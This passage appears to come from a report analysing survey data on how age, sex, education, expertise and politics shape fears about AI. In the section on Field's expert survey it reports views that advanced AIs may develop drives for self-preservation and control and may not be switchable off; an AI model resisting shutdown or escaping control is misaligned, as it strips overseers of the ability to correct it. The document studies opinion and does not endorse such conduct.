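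The positions of Italy and India are reversed in Pew's 2025 survey of adults of all ages, where Italy was among the most concerned countries and India among the least. Young Italians may be far calmer than their parents, and young Indians far more anxious, but differences between the surveys could also produce the reversal without any age gap. GlobeScan would count an Indian student who thinks AI's dangers are very serious and its opportunities enormous as worried, but Pew would not count that student as mainly concerned. GlobeScan also surveyed Indians online, whereas Pew's Indian sample included many people who had never heard of AI.

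GlobeScan gives figures only for Gen Z, so we can't tell whether young people in any country are more worried than older people. It also didn't ask which dangers people had in mind. Its commentary links American anxiety to the job market and mentions that University of Arizona students booed Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, at their graduation. The job market may be the right explanation, but the survey asked about "the dangers of artificial intelligence" in general, so the answers could equally reflect a fear of killer robots.

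### Being young or being born in 2002

If people in their twenties are more afraid than older people of losing work to AI, it may be because they don't have secure careers yet. Researchers call this an age effect, and the fear should fade as they settle. It could instead be a generation effect, in which case people born around 2002, who had chatbots at college, would still be afraid at 50. The events of a particular year can also change the views of all age groups at once, which is a period effect.

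A single survey can't separate the effects of age from those of generation, because everyone born in the same year is about the same age when surveyed. Quinnipiac labels its groups by generation, but in a single poll "Gen Z" and "adults under 30" are the same people. The gap between younger and older people on extinction in YouGov's 2023 data could also reflect either age or generation.

In Pew's surveys, the share of 18–29-year-olds who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. The arrival of gloomier 18-year-olds is unlikely to explain the rise, because the group covers 12 birth years and only two of them were replaced between the surveys. If the other ten had stayed at 61% and every newcomer had expected AI to reduce jobs, the group's figure would have been (10 × 61 + 2 × 100) ÷ 12, or about 68%. Many of the young people who were in the group in both years must therefore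 have changed their minds.

This is even clearer for general concern about AI. In 2024, under-30s were 20 points less likely than people aged 65 and over to be mainly concerned, but by 2026 the gap was only 4 points. A fixed effect of age would have left the gap unchanged, and a fixed effect of generation could have changed it only slowly, so something that happened in those two years affected younger people much more than older people.

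Pew's data can't show why the young reacted more strongly, which could be because of their stage of life or something about their generation. Gallup's results weakly favour stage of life, since pessimism about jobs also rose sharply among people aged 45 to 59, who risk losing a career too late to start another. But Pew found hardly any rise among people aged 50 to 64. GlobeScan's results rule out a simple generational explanation, because young people in Tokyo and Chicago were born in the same years but differ by 28 points. A firmer answer will have to wait until people born between 1997 and 2008 are well into their thirties. If they are less anxious about work by then and a new group of people in their twenties is anxious about it, stage of life was the reason.

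## Do women and men picture different dangers?

American women expect less good from AI than American men do, but women and men are about equally likely to name it as a probable cause of human extinction. *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports the difference in expectations, based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults. Pew asked them what effect AI would have over the next 20 years, first on them personally and then on society.

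| Expected effect of AI over 20 years | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| On them personally: positive | 29% | 17% |
| On them personally: negative | 27% | 33% |
| On them personally: equally positive and negative | 27% | 27% |
| On them personally: not sure | 16% | 22% |
| On society: positive | 22% | 11% |
| On society: negative | 36% | 43% |
| On society: equally positive and negative | 30% | 31% |
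| On society: not sure | 12% | 15% |

Men and women differ more in whether they expect AI to do good than in whether they expect it to do harm. Women were 12 points less likely than men to expect AI to have a good effect on their own lives, but only 6 points more likely to expect a bad one. For society, the gaps were 11 and 7 points. Both sexes were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than on their own lives.

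British women are also pessimistic. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in April and found that 44% of women disagreed that AI is positive for humanity, while 18% agreed. Similarly, 41% disagreed that AI would improve their own lives, while 22% agreed. These questions, like Pew's, don't show what people think will go wrong.

### A sure $1,000 or a coin toss

In *Explaining Women's Skepticism toward Artificial Intelligence* (PNAS Nexus, January 2026), Beatrice Magistro, R. Michael Alvarez and three colleagues tried to explain the gap. According to Caltech, Alvarez's university, the data came from a YouGov opt-in panel in the United States and Canada in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared.

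In the survey described in The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*, 3,049 respondents rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38. The women's average is 11% higher, but the difference is only half a point, and both averages are just below the midpoint of the scale. Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* reports this as women being 11% more likely to think the risks outweigh the benefits, which is a different claim. The researchers found the gender gap about as large as the one on international trade, where women have long been more protectionist than men.

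To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers offered people a choice between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,000. The gamble is also worth $1,000 on average, so only a person's attitude to risk gives them a reason to prefer one option. The researchers classed people who chose the sure money as risk-averse. At every level of education, more women than men chose it.

Among people who chose the gamble, men and women rated AI about equally risky. The gap appeared only among those who took the sure money. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, that women worry more about AI only because more of them avoid risk. If that were the only reason, risk-averse women and risk-averse men would give the same rating.

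One possible reason is that a single question can sort people into only two groups. Someone counts as risk-averse whether they would switch to the gamble for a $2,100 prize or still take the sure $1,000 if the prize were $3,000. The women in the risk-averse group may dislike risk more than the men in it, and they may also have more to lose.

The study's other explanation is that women have more to lose, because they hold more of the clerical, administrative and service jobs that automation threatens. The researchers measured exposure mainly by education, reasoning that graduates can adapt more easily, and checked the results against measures of each occupation's exposure. Graduates of both sexes saw less risk in AI than non-graduates did, but women saw more risk than men with the same level of education.

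Fortune (2026) reports that women also saw more risk than men, both when AI was likely to complement their jobs and when it was likely to automate them. If exposure explained the whole gap, women whose jobs AI is likely to complement would see no more risk than men in the same position. Exposure probably explains some of the gap, but a person's degree and job title are only rough measures of what they stand to lose.

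### When the new jobs are certain

The researchers also ran a preregistered experiment. Participants read about an employer considering generative AI and said how much they supported the plan. The researchers varied the chance that the technology would create more jobs than it destroyed, from 100% down to 30%.

When the odds of a good outcome were 100%, men's and women's support was about equal. At 30%, women's support averaged 2.63 out of five and men's 2.98. Because the researchers set the odds themselves, this is good evidence that worse odds reduce women's support more than men's. Magistro told Northeastern Global News that "it really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty".

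That may be right, but the experiment can't establish it, because lowering the odds makes the plan worse as well as less certain. At 30%, the outcome is easier to predict than at 50%, since the company will probably not add jobs. Women might have withdrawn support because they care more about other people's jobs, or because they expect women to lose theirs first. The lottery question avoids this problem by keeping the average payment the same. Researchers could run a similar experiment on jobs, telling some participants that a company will certainly add 100 jobs and others that it has an even chance of adding 200 or none. If women's support fell further than men's in the second case, uncertainty would be the likely reason.

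ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men* reports that women's support for government intervention grew when job losses looked more likely, while men's barely changed.

### What women and men wrote

The survey also asked people to describe the benefits and risks of AI in their own words. According to the paper's abstract, the researchers analysed the answers with structural topic modelling. In this method, software groups texts by words that tend to occur together, and researchers then test whether some people raise a topic more than others.

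Women and men differed clearly on the benefits of AI. Northeastern Global News reports that women were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than men to say they didn't know what the benefits were, and 2 to 3 points more likely to say they were not sure or that there were none. Men more often mentioned efficiency, productivity and advances in medicine and science. As in Pew's survey, much of the gap between women and men is in how much benefit they expect from AI.

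Women and men both wrote mainly about lost jobs, lost skills and financial inequality when describing risks. Women put more weight on job security and the loss of human interaction, according to The Brighter Side of News. An earlier conference version of the work, *Risk and the Gender Gap in Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence* by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, also found that women were more likely to emphasise economic risks such as job displacement.

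It is less clear whether women or men worried more about misuse, misinformation and loss of control. The Brighter Side of News reports that women worried more about these too, but contrasts them with the worries about jobs and human contact. That contrast would make sense only if men worried more about one of the two sets, so the article is too unclear to establish which sex more often imagines AI escaping control.

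### Children, surveillance and extinction

The widest gap between men and women concerns children. *AI Poses Disproportionate Risks to Women*, West's 2023 commentary for Brookings, a US think tank, cites an Axios and Morning Consult survey in which 53% of women and 26% of men said they would not let their children use AI products. In the same survey, 4% of women and 31% of men said they would let their children use chatbots for any purpose. West attributes women's concern to worries about economic and personal security and fear of sweeping change, and notes that deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos) mostly target women. But a mother may ban chatbots because she expects her son to use them to do his homework, so the survey is better evidence of caution than of an imagined catastrophe.

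Women and men differ less about extinction than about AI in general. In YouGov's August 2025 poll of Americans, 40% of women and 31% of men thought AI's drawbacks for society outweighed its benefits, while 17% of women and 33% of men thought the reverse. But 17% of women and 16% of men chose AI as a likely cause of human extinction. The same people answered both questions, so a difference in samples can't explain the contrast.

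In the poll, women were more likely than men to feel fairly negative about AI (23% against 16%) and much less likely to feel positive, but about as likely to feel very negative (20% against 19%). If belief in extinction is most common among people who strongly dislike AI, this would help explain why women and men are about equally likely to hold it.

The margin of error for the difference on extinction is about 6 points, given the weighting and a sample of 640 women and 488 men, so a modest gap in either direction could exist. Men were also much more likely than women to choose an asteroid (27% to 17%), which may have lowered the share of men who chose AI. In Rethink Priorities' free-recall study in Britain, men were slightly more likely to mention AI, but the estimate is compatible with no difference.

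*Concern about loss of control* needs to be measured separately, because a person can expect AI to disobey people without expecting it to kill everyone. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, Uğur and Dursun (2025) surveyed 1,151 adults in 2024 and measured nine attitudes on a scale from 1 to 5. Women averaged 3.10 and men 2.95 on fear of a machine revolt, a measure that included the statement that AI may one day act against human control. Men scored slightly higher on fear of losing jobs to AI, at 2.95 to women's 2.83, the opposite of the North American pattern.

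The gaps for job loss and machine revolt were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. If a researcher runs nine independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. Uğur and Dursun therefore used the Holm–Bonferroni method, which ranks the results by p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups don't really differ. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 9, the next below 0.05 ÷ 8, and so on until one fails. Three gaps passed, so the next threshold was 0.05 ÷ 6, or about 0.008. The p-values for job loss and machine revolt were 0.039 and 0.040, both above that threshold.

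One of the gaps that passed was in what the researchers call technoparanoia, a fear of surveillance, control and misuse. Women averaged 3.49 and men 3.27. The difference is small. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would score higher than a randomly chosen man about 56% of the time. The researchers, at Sakarya University in Türkiye, recruited people through mailing lists, social media and printed questionnaires, so the result may not hold for any national population.

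*Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight* also found that in Spain and Germany, men and women differed little, if at all, in their support for regulating AI for safety. More than 60% of participants there supported much stricter oversight. Women's greater concern therefore seems strongest on questions about jobs, children or everyday benefits. The evidence that men and women view extinction differently is weak, and there is too little evidence on loss of control to show a difference or rule one out.

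### Less use, or more willingness to say "don't know"

The PNAS Nexus study tested risk aversion and job exposure. Its main models adjusted for age, education and country, but apparently not for how much people used AI. Women might be more negative because they have less experience of how AI can help them. In *Gender differences in artificial intelligence*, women reported more anxiety about AI than men did, and less use and knowledge of it.

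Women's lower use of AI is a weaker explanation for the gap in attitudes than it was in 2023. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports that 50% of men and 47% of women use chatbots, up from 39% and 28% two years earlier. In the same February survey, women were much less hopeful than men, so the gap in attitudes remains even though most of the gap in use has closed.

Men are still more likely than women to use chatbots daily (27% versus 20%), but this can't explain the whole difference either. Suppose that men and women who use chatbots equally often have identical views, and that 60% of daily users and 10% of everyone else expect AI to be good for them personally. Then 23.5% of men (0.27 × 60% + 0.73 × 10%) and 20% of women would expect this, a gap of 3.5 points, compared with the 12 points Pew found. Even if every daily user expected this and nobody else did, the gap would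 be only 7 points.

People may also avoid AI because they are worried about it. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) used government survey data from 9,172 British adults in 2023 and 2024. In those surveys, 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI at least weekly for personal purposes. The gap was especially wide among people worried about AI's effects on mental health and the environment, and beliefs about AI's risks to society predicted women's use better than men's. Stephany and Duszynski argue that women's caution may be a reasonable response to real harms. But the two surveys questioned different people, so they can't show whether worry came before or after low use.

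The theory about use makes the wrong prediction about extinction. In YouGov's 2023 poll, frequent users of AI were more concerned about extinction than people who never used it. If that is still true, men's heavier use should make them more afraid of extinction than women. Women could then be more worried than men who use AI just as much, even though the overall results for men and women are nearly equal. Testing this would require comparing men and women at the same level of use.

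The last explanation is that women are more likely to say "don't know". This lowers the share of women who give a positive answer, but also the share who give a negative one. If we exclude people who told Pew they were not sure about AI's effect on them, about 32% of men and 42% of women expect it to be negative. The gap grows from 6 points to 10, so the uncertain answers made the difference in pessimism look smaller.

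"Don't know" answers are harder to interpret in the PNAS Nexus study, where they were one of the main differences between the sexes. A woman who writes that she doesn't know the benefits of AI may doubt that there are any, or may feel unqualified to comment. Men do report more confidence than women. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 68% of men and 44% of women said they understood the issues surrounding AI at least a fair amount. But the poll didn't test people's knowledge, so some of the men may have been as unsure as the women but less willing to say so.

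## Do education, occupation and technical training change what people fear?

In Germany, people without a university degree are about twice as likely as graduates to see generative AI as a threat to their jobs, but in Britain a degree seems to make no difference. Florian Stoeckel of the University of Exeter led both surveys.

In spring 2025, YouGov surveyed more than 11,000 adults in the United Kingdom, Germany, Hungary, Poland, Italy, the Netherlands, Austria and Spain for the wider study described in the University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security*. On average, about a third saw generative AI as a threat to their job security, a third as an opportunity and a third as both.

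The same groups were more likely to feel threatened almost everywhere. People over 30 saw a threat more often than younger people in every country, by about ten points in Italy and Austria, and women did so more often than men in most countries (41% against 34% in the UK). The widest gap in every country was between people who used generative AI and people who didn't. In the UK, 48% of non-users and 21% of users saw a threat, compared with 29% and 16% in Hungary. Stoeckel found this consistency striking because the eight countries differ greatly in wages, labour markets and welfare systems.

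He reports results by social class, but not by income. In the UK, 58% of people who called themselves working class saw a threat, compared with 32% of those who called themselves middle or upper class. A gap in this direction is believable, but its size is odd. Judging by the figures for men and women, about 37% of all British respondents saw a threat. The class figures average out to 37% only if about a fifth of respondents were working class, but British pollsters usually find that about half the population call themselves working class. The 58% may therefore describe a narrower group than everyone who uses that label.

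### Degrees and occupations

The University of Exeter's *Research shows social divides in how Germans use and perceive Generative AI* and *Research shows stark social divides in AI use in the workplace* describe two national surveys, each of just over 1,000 people, that cover education and occupation.

| Share who see a threat to their job | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals and managers | 24% | 14% |
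| Administrative, sales and service workers | 39% | 27% |
| Manual workers | 35% | 30% |
| Graduates | no clear difference | 16% |
| People without a degree | no clear difference | 31% |

Professionals and managers felt safest in both countries. Office and shop workers felt slightly more threatened than manual workers in Britain and slightly less threatened in Germany, but with samples of this size, those differences could easily be due to chance.

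The gap between German graduates and others is too wide to be due to chance. Graduates may feel safer because more of them use AI, but that is probably not the whole explanation. In Germany, 13% of users and 37% of non-users saw a threat. For AI use to explain the whole gap, about 88% of graduates and 25% of everyone else would have to be users, and 88% seems far too high.

In Britain, the difference in AI use between graduates and others would produce a much smaller gap. The press release lists 57% of graduates and 75% of others as private users of AI, but it also reports that graduates use AI more, so these are almost certainly the shares of non-users, which leaves 43% and 25% as users. Given how users and non-users answered, this difference would make graduates about 5 points less likely to see AI as a threat, a gap that a survey of 1,061 people could miss. Education may therefore have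 a small effect in Britain, but probably not one as large as in Germany.

AI use may depend on a person's job. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) compares users and non-users who all work in the public sector, in several countries. The non-users were only slightly more concerned about job security.

Asking people about their own jobs also doesn't show what they expect to happen to everyone else. In *What is Work For?* (2026), workers in Britain and the United States thought AI would be worse for society than for themselves. Stoeckel asked only about jobs, so his surveys can't show whether people in different occupations differ in their other fears, but Anthropic's interviews with Claude users might.

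A Saudi survey did cover several fears. *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that concern about relying too much on AI was highest among people with bachelor's degrees (an average of 0.54, which probably means 54% ticked it) and doctorates (0.50). Concern about losing skills was highest among people with bachelor's degrees (0.47), and concern about losing jobs was highest among people with master's degrees (0.35). The paper concludes that education affects what people worry about as well as how much they worry. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since people with bachelor's and master's degrees were both more concerned about losing skills than about losing jobs.

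### What AI researchers worry about most

People who build or study AI have much more specific training than most graduates. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of them, run from University College London in June and July 2024. The team identified 165,226 people who had recently published AI papers, emailed 99,516 of them at random, and analysed 4,260 responses from people working in 92 countries. Of the respondents, 71% had a doctorate, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and 81% were men.

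*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analyses answers from 3,718 people to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers first tried topic modelling, but it didn't help, so they sorted the answers by hand. One of them sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. After discussing these, the team settled on 51 categories and assigned up to three to each answer. Karanam, the main coder, explains that reading the answers caught nuances that software might have missed, but that the team's own judgement shaped the categories.

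Malicious use was the most common concern at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth, at 3.4%, or about 126 people. One respondent, whose answer was classed as malicious use, ruled out a rogue superintelligence and worried about how people would use much "more stupid" systems for their own benefit.

With 51 categories, any broad fear can look rare because the answers expressing it are split among several of them. Fears about AI escaping human control, for example, could be coded as existential risk, as alignment and control (4.0%) or as disempowerment (1.0%). Together these three categories cover between 4% and 8.4% of answers, depending on how many answers received more than one of the codes. The researchers also combined four categories about how people use AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use),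 and nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one. Bad uses of AI were therefore mentioned about three times as often as loss of control, or more.

The line between the top two categories is less clear. "Malicious use" covered deliberate harm and "misuse" covered incorrect or inappropriate use, but the example given for misuse, a remark about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", sounds deliberate. Karanam found that few respondents described a specific use, so even specialists mostly named a harm without explaining how it would come about.

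Researchers' concerns differed more by what they expected of AI than by where they worked. About 3% of both university and industry researchers named existential risk. But among the 51% who agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, about 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. The researchers who disagreed were much more likely to worry about hype (10% against 2%).

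Researchers chose much the same harms as the British public when given a fixed list. O'Donovan and colleagues took the list from a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics, and in both surveys the three most common choices were disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77%, 65% and 59% of the researchers chose these, respectively. The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social interaction.

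The researchers and the public differed much more on benefits. Fewer than 1% of researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. The researchers came from all over the world and the public only from Britain, but the team found no substantial differences when it checked the British researchers separately. Technical training thus goes with much less concern, but not with concern about different harms.

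### The most worrying danger and the most likely one

Respondents could name only one main worry, and a researcher who thinks misinformation is certain and extinction has a one-in-twenty chance could reasonably name either. The 3.4% therefore can't show how many of the others think extinction is unlikely.

AI researchers do give substantial probabilities of catastrophe when asked. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Katja Grace defends the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that she led. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power was 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question. The median was also 5% among those who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. But Grace adds that AI researchers commonly express more concern about other issues than about extinction, so the two surveys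 don't contradict each other.

Each team criticizes the other's approach. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking experts for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their views are. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubts that most people answering such surveys are "performing a careful risk analysis". The form of the question also matters. Grace mentions a 2023 study in which people estimated the chance of extinction to be almost a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". She knows of no other study with this result.

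Grace's main complaint about the London survey is that few people took part. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who began the survey. The 4,260 responses analysed amount to about 4% of the invitations, compared with 15% for the 2023 survey, which paid people to take part. Both of these rates are low enough that the views of researchers who did not respond could affect the results.

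### A tool or an agent

Experts also disagree about what kind of thing AI is. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 people with training or experience in AI how strongly they agreed with nine statements. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. People who leaned towards the opposing view, of AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

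Field found that some beliefs tend to go together, but this doesn't show that the experts form two separate camps. 77% of them agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least 20% of the experts must have agreed with both.

| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
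|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The three groups differed little on whether AIs will try to preserve themselves but greatly on whether people could still turn them off. It seems that many academics and engineers can imagine AI starting to escape human control but expect someone to stop it, while the safety researchers expect that no one will succeed.

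That contrast depends on a very small group, however. Probably only seven safety researchers answered, because their average for each of the nine statements is a whole number divided by seven. Field also recruited most of them through a single AI safety fellowship, whose members are likely to think alike.

Field also measured how well all the experts knew some ideas from AI safety. Only 23% knew at least a fair amount about scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts who did, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI, compared with 41% of the others. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of intelligent systems to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are. Among the experts, 21% knew this idea at least fairly well, and 63% had at most heard its name. Those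 who knew it were less likely to expect AIs to be mere tools (29% against 41%), but there were only about 23 of them, so the gap could be chance.

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the safety literature. But people who already fear losing control of AI may also seek out that literature, while sceptics may see no reason to read it. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology. Opinions changed only slightly, but an experiment based on a few minutes' reading can't show how years of study would affect them.

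### A hundred influential people and 330 others

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the hopes and fears of the US public with those of the 100 people on Time magazine's 2023 list of the most influential figures in AI. The researchers picked out the hopes and fears of these "influencers" (their term) from Time's interviews and rewrote them in a uniform style. They also recruited a sample of 330 people on Prolific that matched the US population on age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning, and asked them to write down their own hopes and fears.

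Both the public and the influencers mentioned lost jobs more than anything else. Some members of the public described a full pathway, in which companies choose AI because it needs no health insurance or time off, and the lost jobs lead to poverty and then unrest. The influencers spoke more about privacy and about AI setting off arms races and conflicts between countries. The public's main themes included misinformation but not international conflict.

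The researchers conclude that the public fears AI getting out of control, but this was not among the main themes in what participants wrote. It appeared in a later task, where they chose between pairs of priorities taken from the influencers' interviews. Of the 40 priorities, keeping AI under human oversight ranked third and preventing AI from destroying humanity ranked sixth. By then, participants had read the views of at least five influencers, which may have suggested the idea to them.

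Time's list included 43 chief executives and founders as well as artists and political advisers, and its journalists tailored their questions to each person's achievements. An adviser who talks about arms races may do so because a reporter asked about foreign policy. These interviews are therefore not a sound comparison of trained and untrained people.

Within the public sample, Moreira and colleagues found that participants with more and less knowledge mentioned lost job opportunities equally often (22 times each), and biased AI equally often (18 times each). Those with less knowledge gave simple examples close to their own lives, while those with more described wider effects and weighed benefits against drawbacks. The numbers are small, but the comparison suggests that people with more knowledge have the same fears and explain them in more detail.

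### Kind or detail

AI researchers also seem to bring up extinction about as often as ordinary users of AI do. Existential risk makes up about 2.5% of all the concerns in the London team's study of researchers and 2.9% of those in Anthropic's interviews with Claude users. It appears in 3.4% of the researchers' answers and 6.7% of the users' interviews, but the London team asked for one worry and gave each answer about 1.4 codes on average, whereas the Claude users raised 2.3 concerns each. The two teams defined their categories differently, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign that technical training makes people much more or less likely to think of extinction.

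Experts do not agree on one pathway either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose, from a list of 24 risks, the three that most concerned them for the years up to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, chosen by 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power, chosen by 23.5%. If the experts had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk, so even the most common choice was picked only about twice as often as chance would predict.

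General technical training therefore seems to change the details of the pathways people imagine more than the kind of pathway. Training in AI safety may be an exception, because the people who have it are the ones who doubt that anyone could switch off a misbehaving AI. These studies did not measure people's views before the training, so it is unknown whether the training caused that doubt or attracted people who already had it. To help find out, researchers could ask students at the start and end of an AI safety course to describe how AI might lead to disaster, and do the same with students on an ordinary machine-learning course.

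## Do left and right fear different AI disasters?

Republicans and Democrats in the United States now worry about AI about equally, and mostly about the same harms. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that in June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats in earlier surveys, going back to 2021. In 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans told YouGov that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023).

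The largest survey to look for a party divide comes from an AI company, Anthropic (2026), which had YouGov question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 for its first Public Record. Respondents chose the harms that concerned them from a list of 20 possible harms and rated how worried they were. Job loss was the top concern in both parties, at 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans. Among all respondents, 56% worried about people becoming unable to think for themselves, which Anthropic calls cognitive dependency, and 52% about misinformation. Anthropic concluded that on most questions AI "did not heavily divide Americans" by party.

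With a sample that large, the five-point gap on job loss is almost certainly real, but it is small. The write-up gives party figures for only that one of the 20 harms, so it is weak evidence that the parties imagine the same disasters. Anthropic also counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried" as worried, and it noted that people differed mainly in how strongly they held their views. In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 11 points for being at least somewhat concerned about AI (89% to 78%) but 21 points for being very concerned (49% to 28%). Pew's question doesn't measure intensity either, because a very worried Democrat and a slightly worried Republican can both be more concerned than excited.

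A much smaller study covered more of the pathways that end in catastrophe. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning, asked 403 people in the United States to rate 16 concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned") (Travis M., *Study Report*). Whether people were conservative or progressive did not predict their average rating. Women and people who called themselves spiritual were slightly more concerned, but all 12 characteristics the researchers tested together explained only 8% of the variation in average ratings.

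Conservatives worried less about AI causing inequality (a correlation of −0.22, on a scale from −1 to 1) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16). Politics accounted for about 5% of the variation in concern about inequality (the square of −0.22). The researchers found no notable link between politics and concern about authoritarian control, job loss, autonomous weapons or superintelligence.

However, the study reported only correlations stronger than 0.15, and a weaker one can still matter. If half the sample were on the left and half on the right, a correlation of 0.15 would put their average ratings about 0.3 standard deviations apart. If the ratings also followed a bell curve, about 56% of one side and 44% of the other would be above the midpoint, a gap of 12 points. The study is good evidence that politics explains little of why some Americans worry more than others, but it can't rule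 out party gaps of about ten points on particular harms. Larger polls do find gaps of about that size.

### Thirteen areas of life

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports results by party for 13 areas in which AI might do good or harm over the next ten years. The centre, at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adults from a randomly recruited panel in February and March 2026, and 1,320 in June and July. Of these, 1,241 took part both times.

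| Share expecting a negative effect on | Asked in | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | Summer | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| Employment and jobs | Summer | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| Children's safety online | Summer | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| The environment | Summer | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| Accuracy of online news and information | Summer | 57% | 45% | 12 |
| Mental health | Spring | 52% | 46% | 6 |
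| The creative arts | Spring | 49% | 40% | 9 |
| US competition with China | Spring | 47% | 40% | 7 |
| Education and skills | Summer | 46% | 33% | 13 |
| The economy | Spring | 45% | 30% | 15 |
| Household utility costs | Spring | 45% | 31% | 14 |
| Government services | Spring | 37% | 26% | 11 |
| Medical research | Spring | 17% | 13% | 4 |

Democrats were gloomier about every area, by an average of 11 points. The margin of error for most of these gaps is 7 or 8 points, so the smallest ones, on mental health, China and medical research, could be due to chance.

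Yet the two parties rank the areas in nearly the same order. The correlation between their rankings is about 0.94, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Privacy, jobs and children's safety are the top three for both. Only the environment clearly differs in rank, at fourth among Democrats and eighth among Republicans. Subtracting the average gap of 11 points, as a crude adjustment for the difference in general concern, leaves gaps of 10 points for the environment, 5 for jobs and 4 for the economy. This suggests that the parties differ much more in how many harms they expect than in which ones.

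Most of this difference disappears when the question is general. In the summer survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI's overall effect on the country to be negative. Many Democrats may be weighing the harms against the gains they expect in medicine. In each party, 57% thought AI would be good for medical research.

### Jobs

The party gap on jobs appears across pollsters and question wordings. In Quinnipiac's poll, 78% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans expected AI to reduce job opportunities. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey of 2,177 US citizens in February and March, found that 68% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans were concerned about the effect of technology on the job market. These gaps of 17 and 14 points are close to Annenberg's 16. Anthropic's 5-point gap is smaller, possibly because its survey took place months earlier. Even so, at least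 half of Republicans in all four surveys expect or worry about harm to jobs.

It is much less clear whether Democrats fear more for their own jobs than Republicans do. In Annenberg's spring survey, 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans worried that AI could cost them their job or some of their hours. Leaving out people who don't work raises the figures to about 48% and 30%. But in a Quinnipiac poll in March of the same year, 24% of employed Democrats and 26% of employed Republicans were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete.

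Losing a few hours of work a week is milder than having one's job become obsolete, and Democrats may be quicker to expect it. The pollsters also define the parties differently. Annenberg counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it, which leaves very few independents, while Quinnipiac reports independents separately, and 34% of them were concerned about their jobs. If the worried independents lean Democratic, Annenberg's method would make Democrats look more anxious. Without a survey that asks the same people both questions, the party gap in worry about one's own job is too uncertain to support a conclusion.

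### Surveillance and weapons in whose hands?

Large majorities of both parties told YouGov they were concerned about technology's effects on misinformation (89% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans), personal privacy (84% and 80%) and government surveillance (81% and 72%). The parties were about equally concerned about its effects on elections (73% and 74%). The questions were about technology in general, so some people may have been thinking of social media or phone tracking rather than AI.

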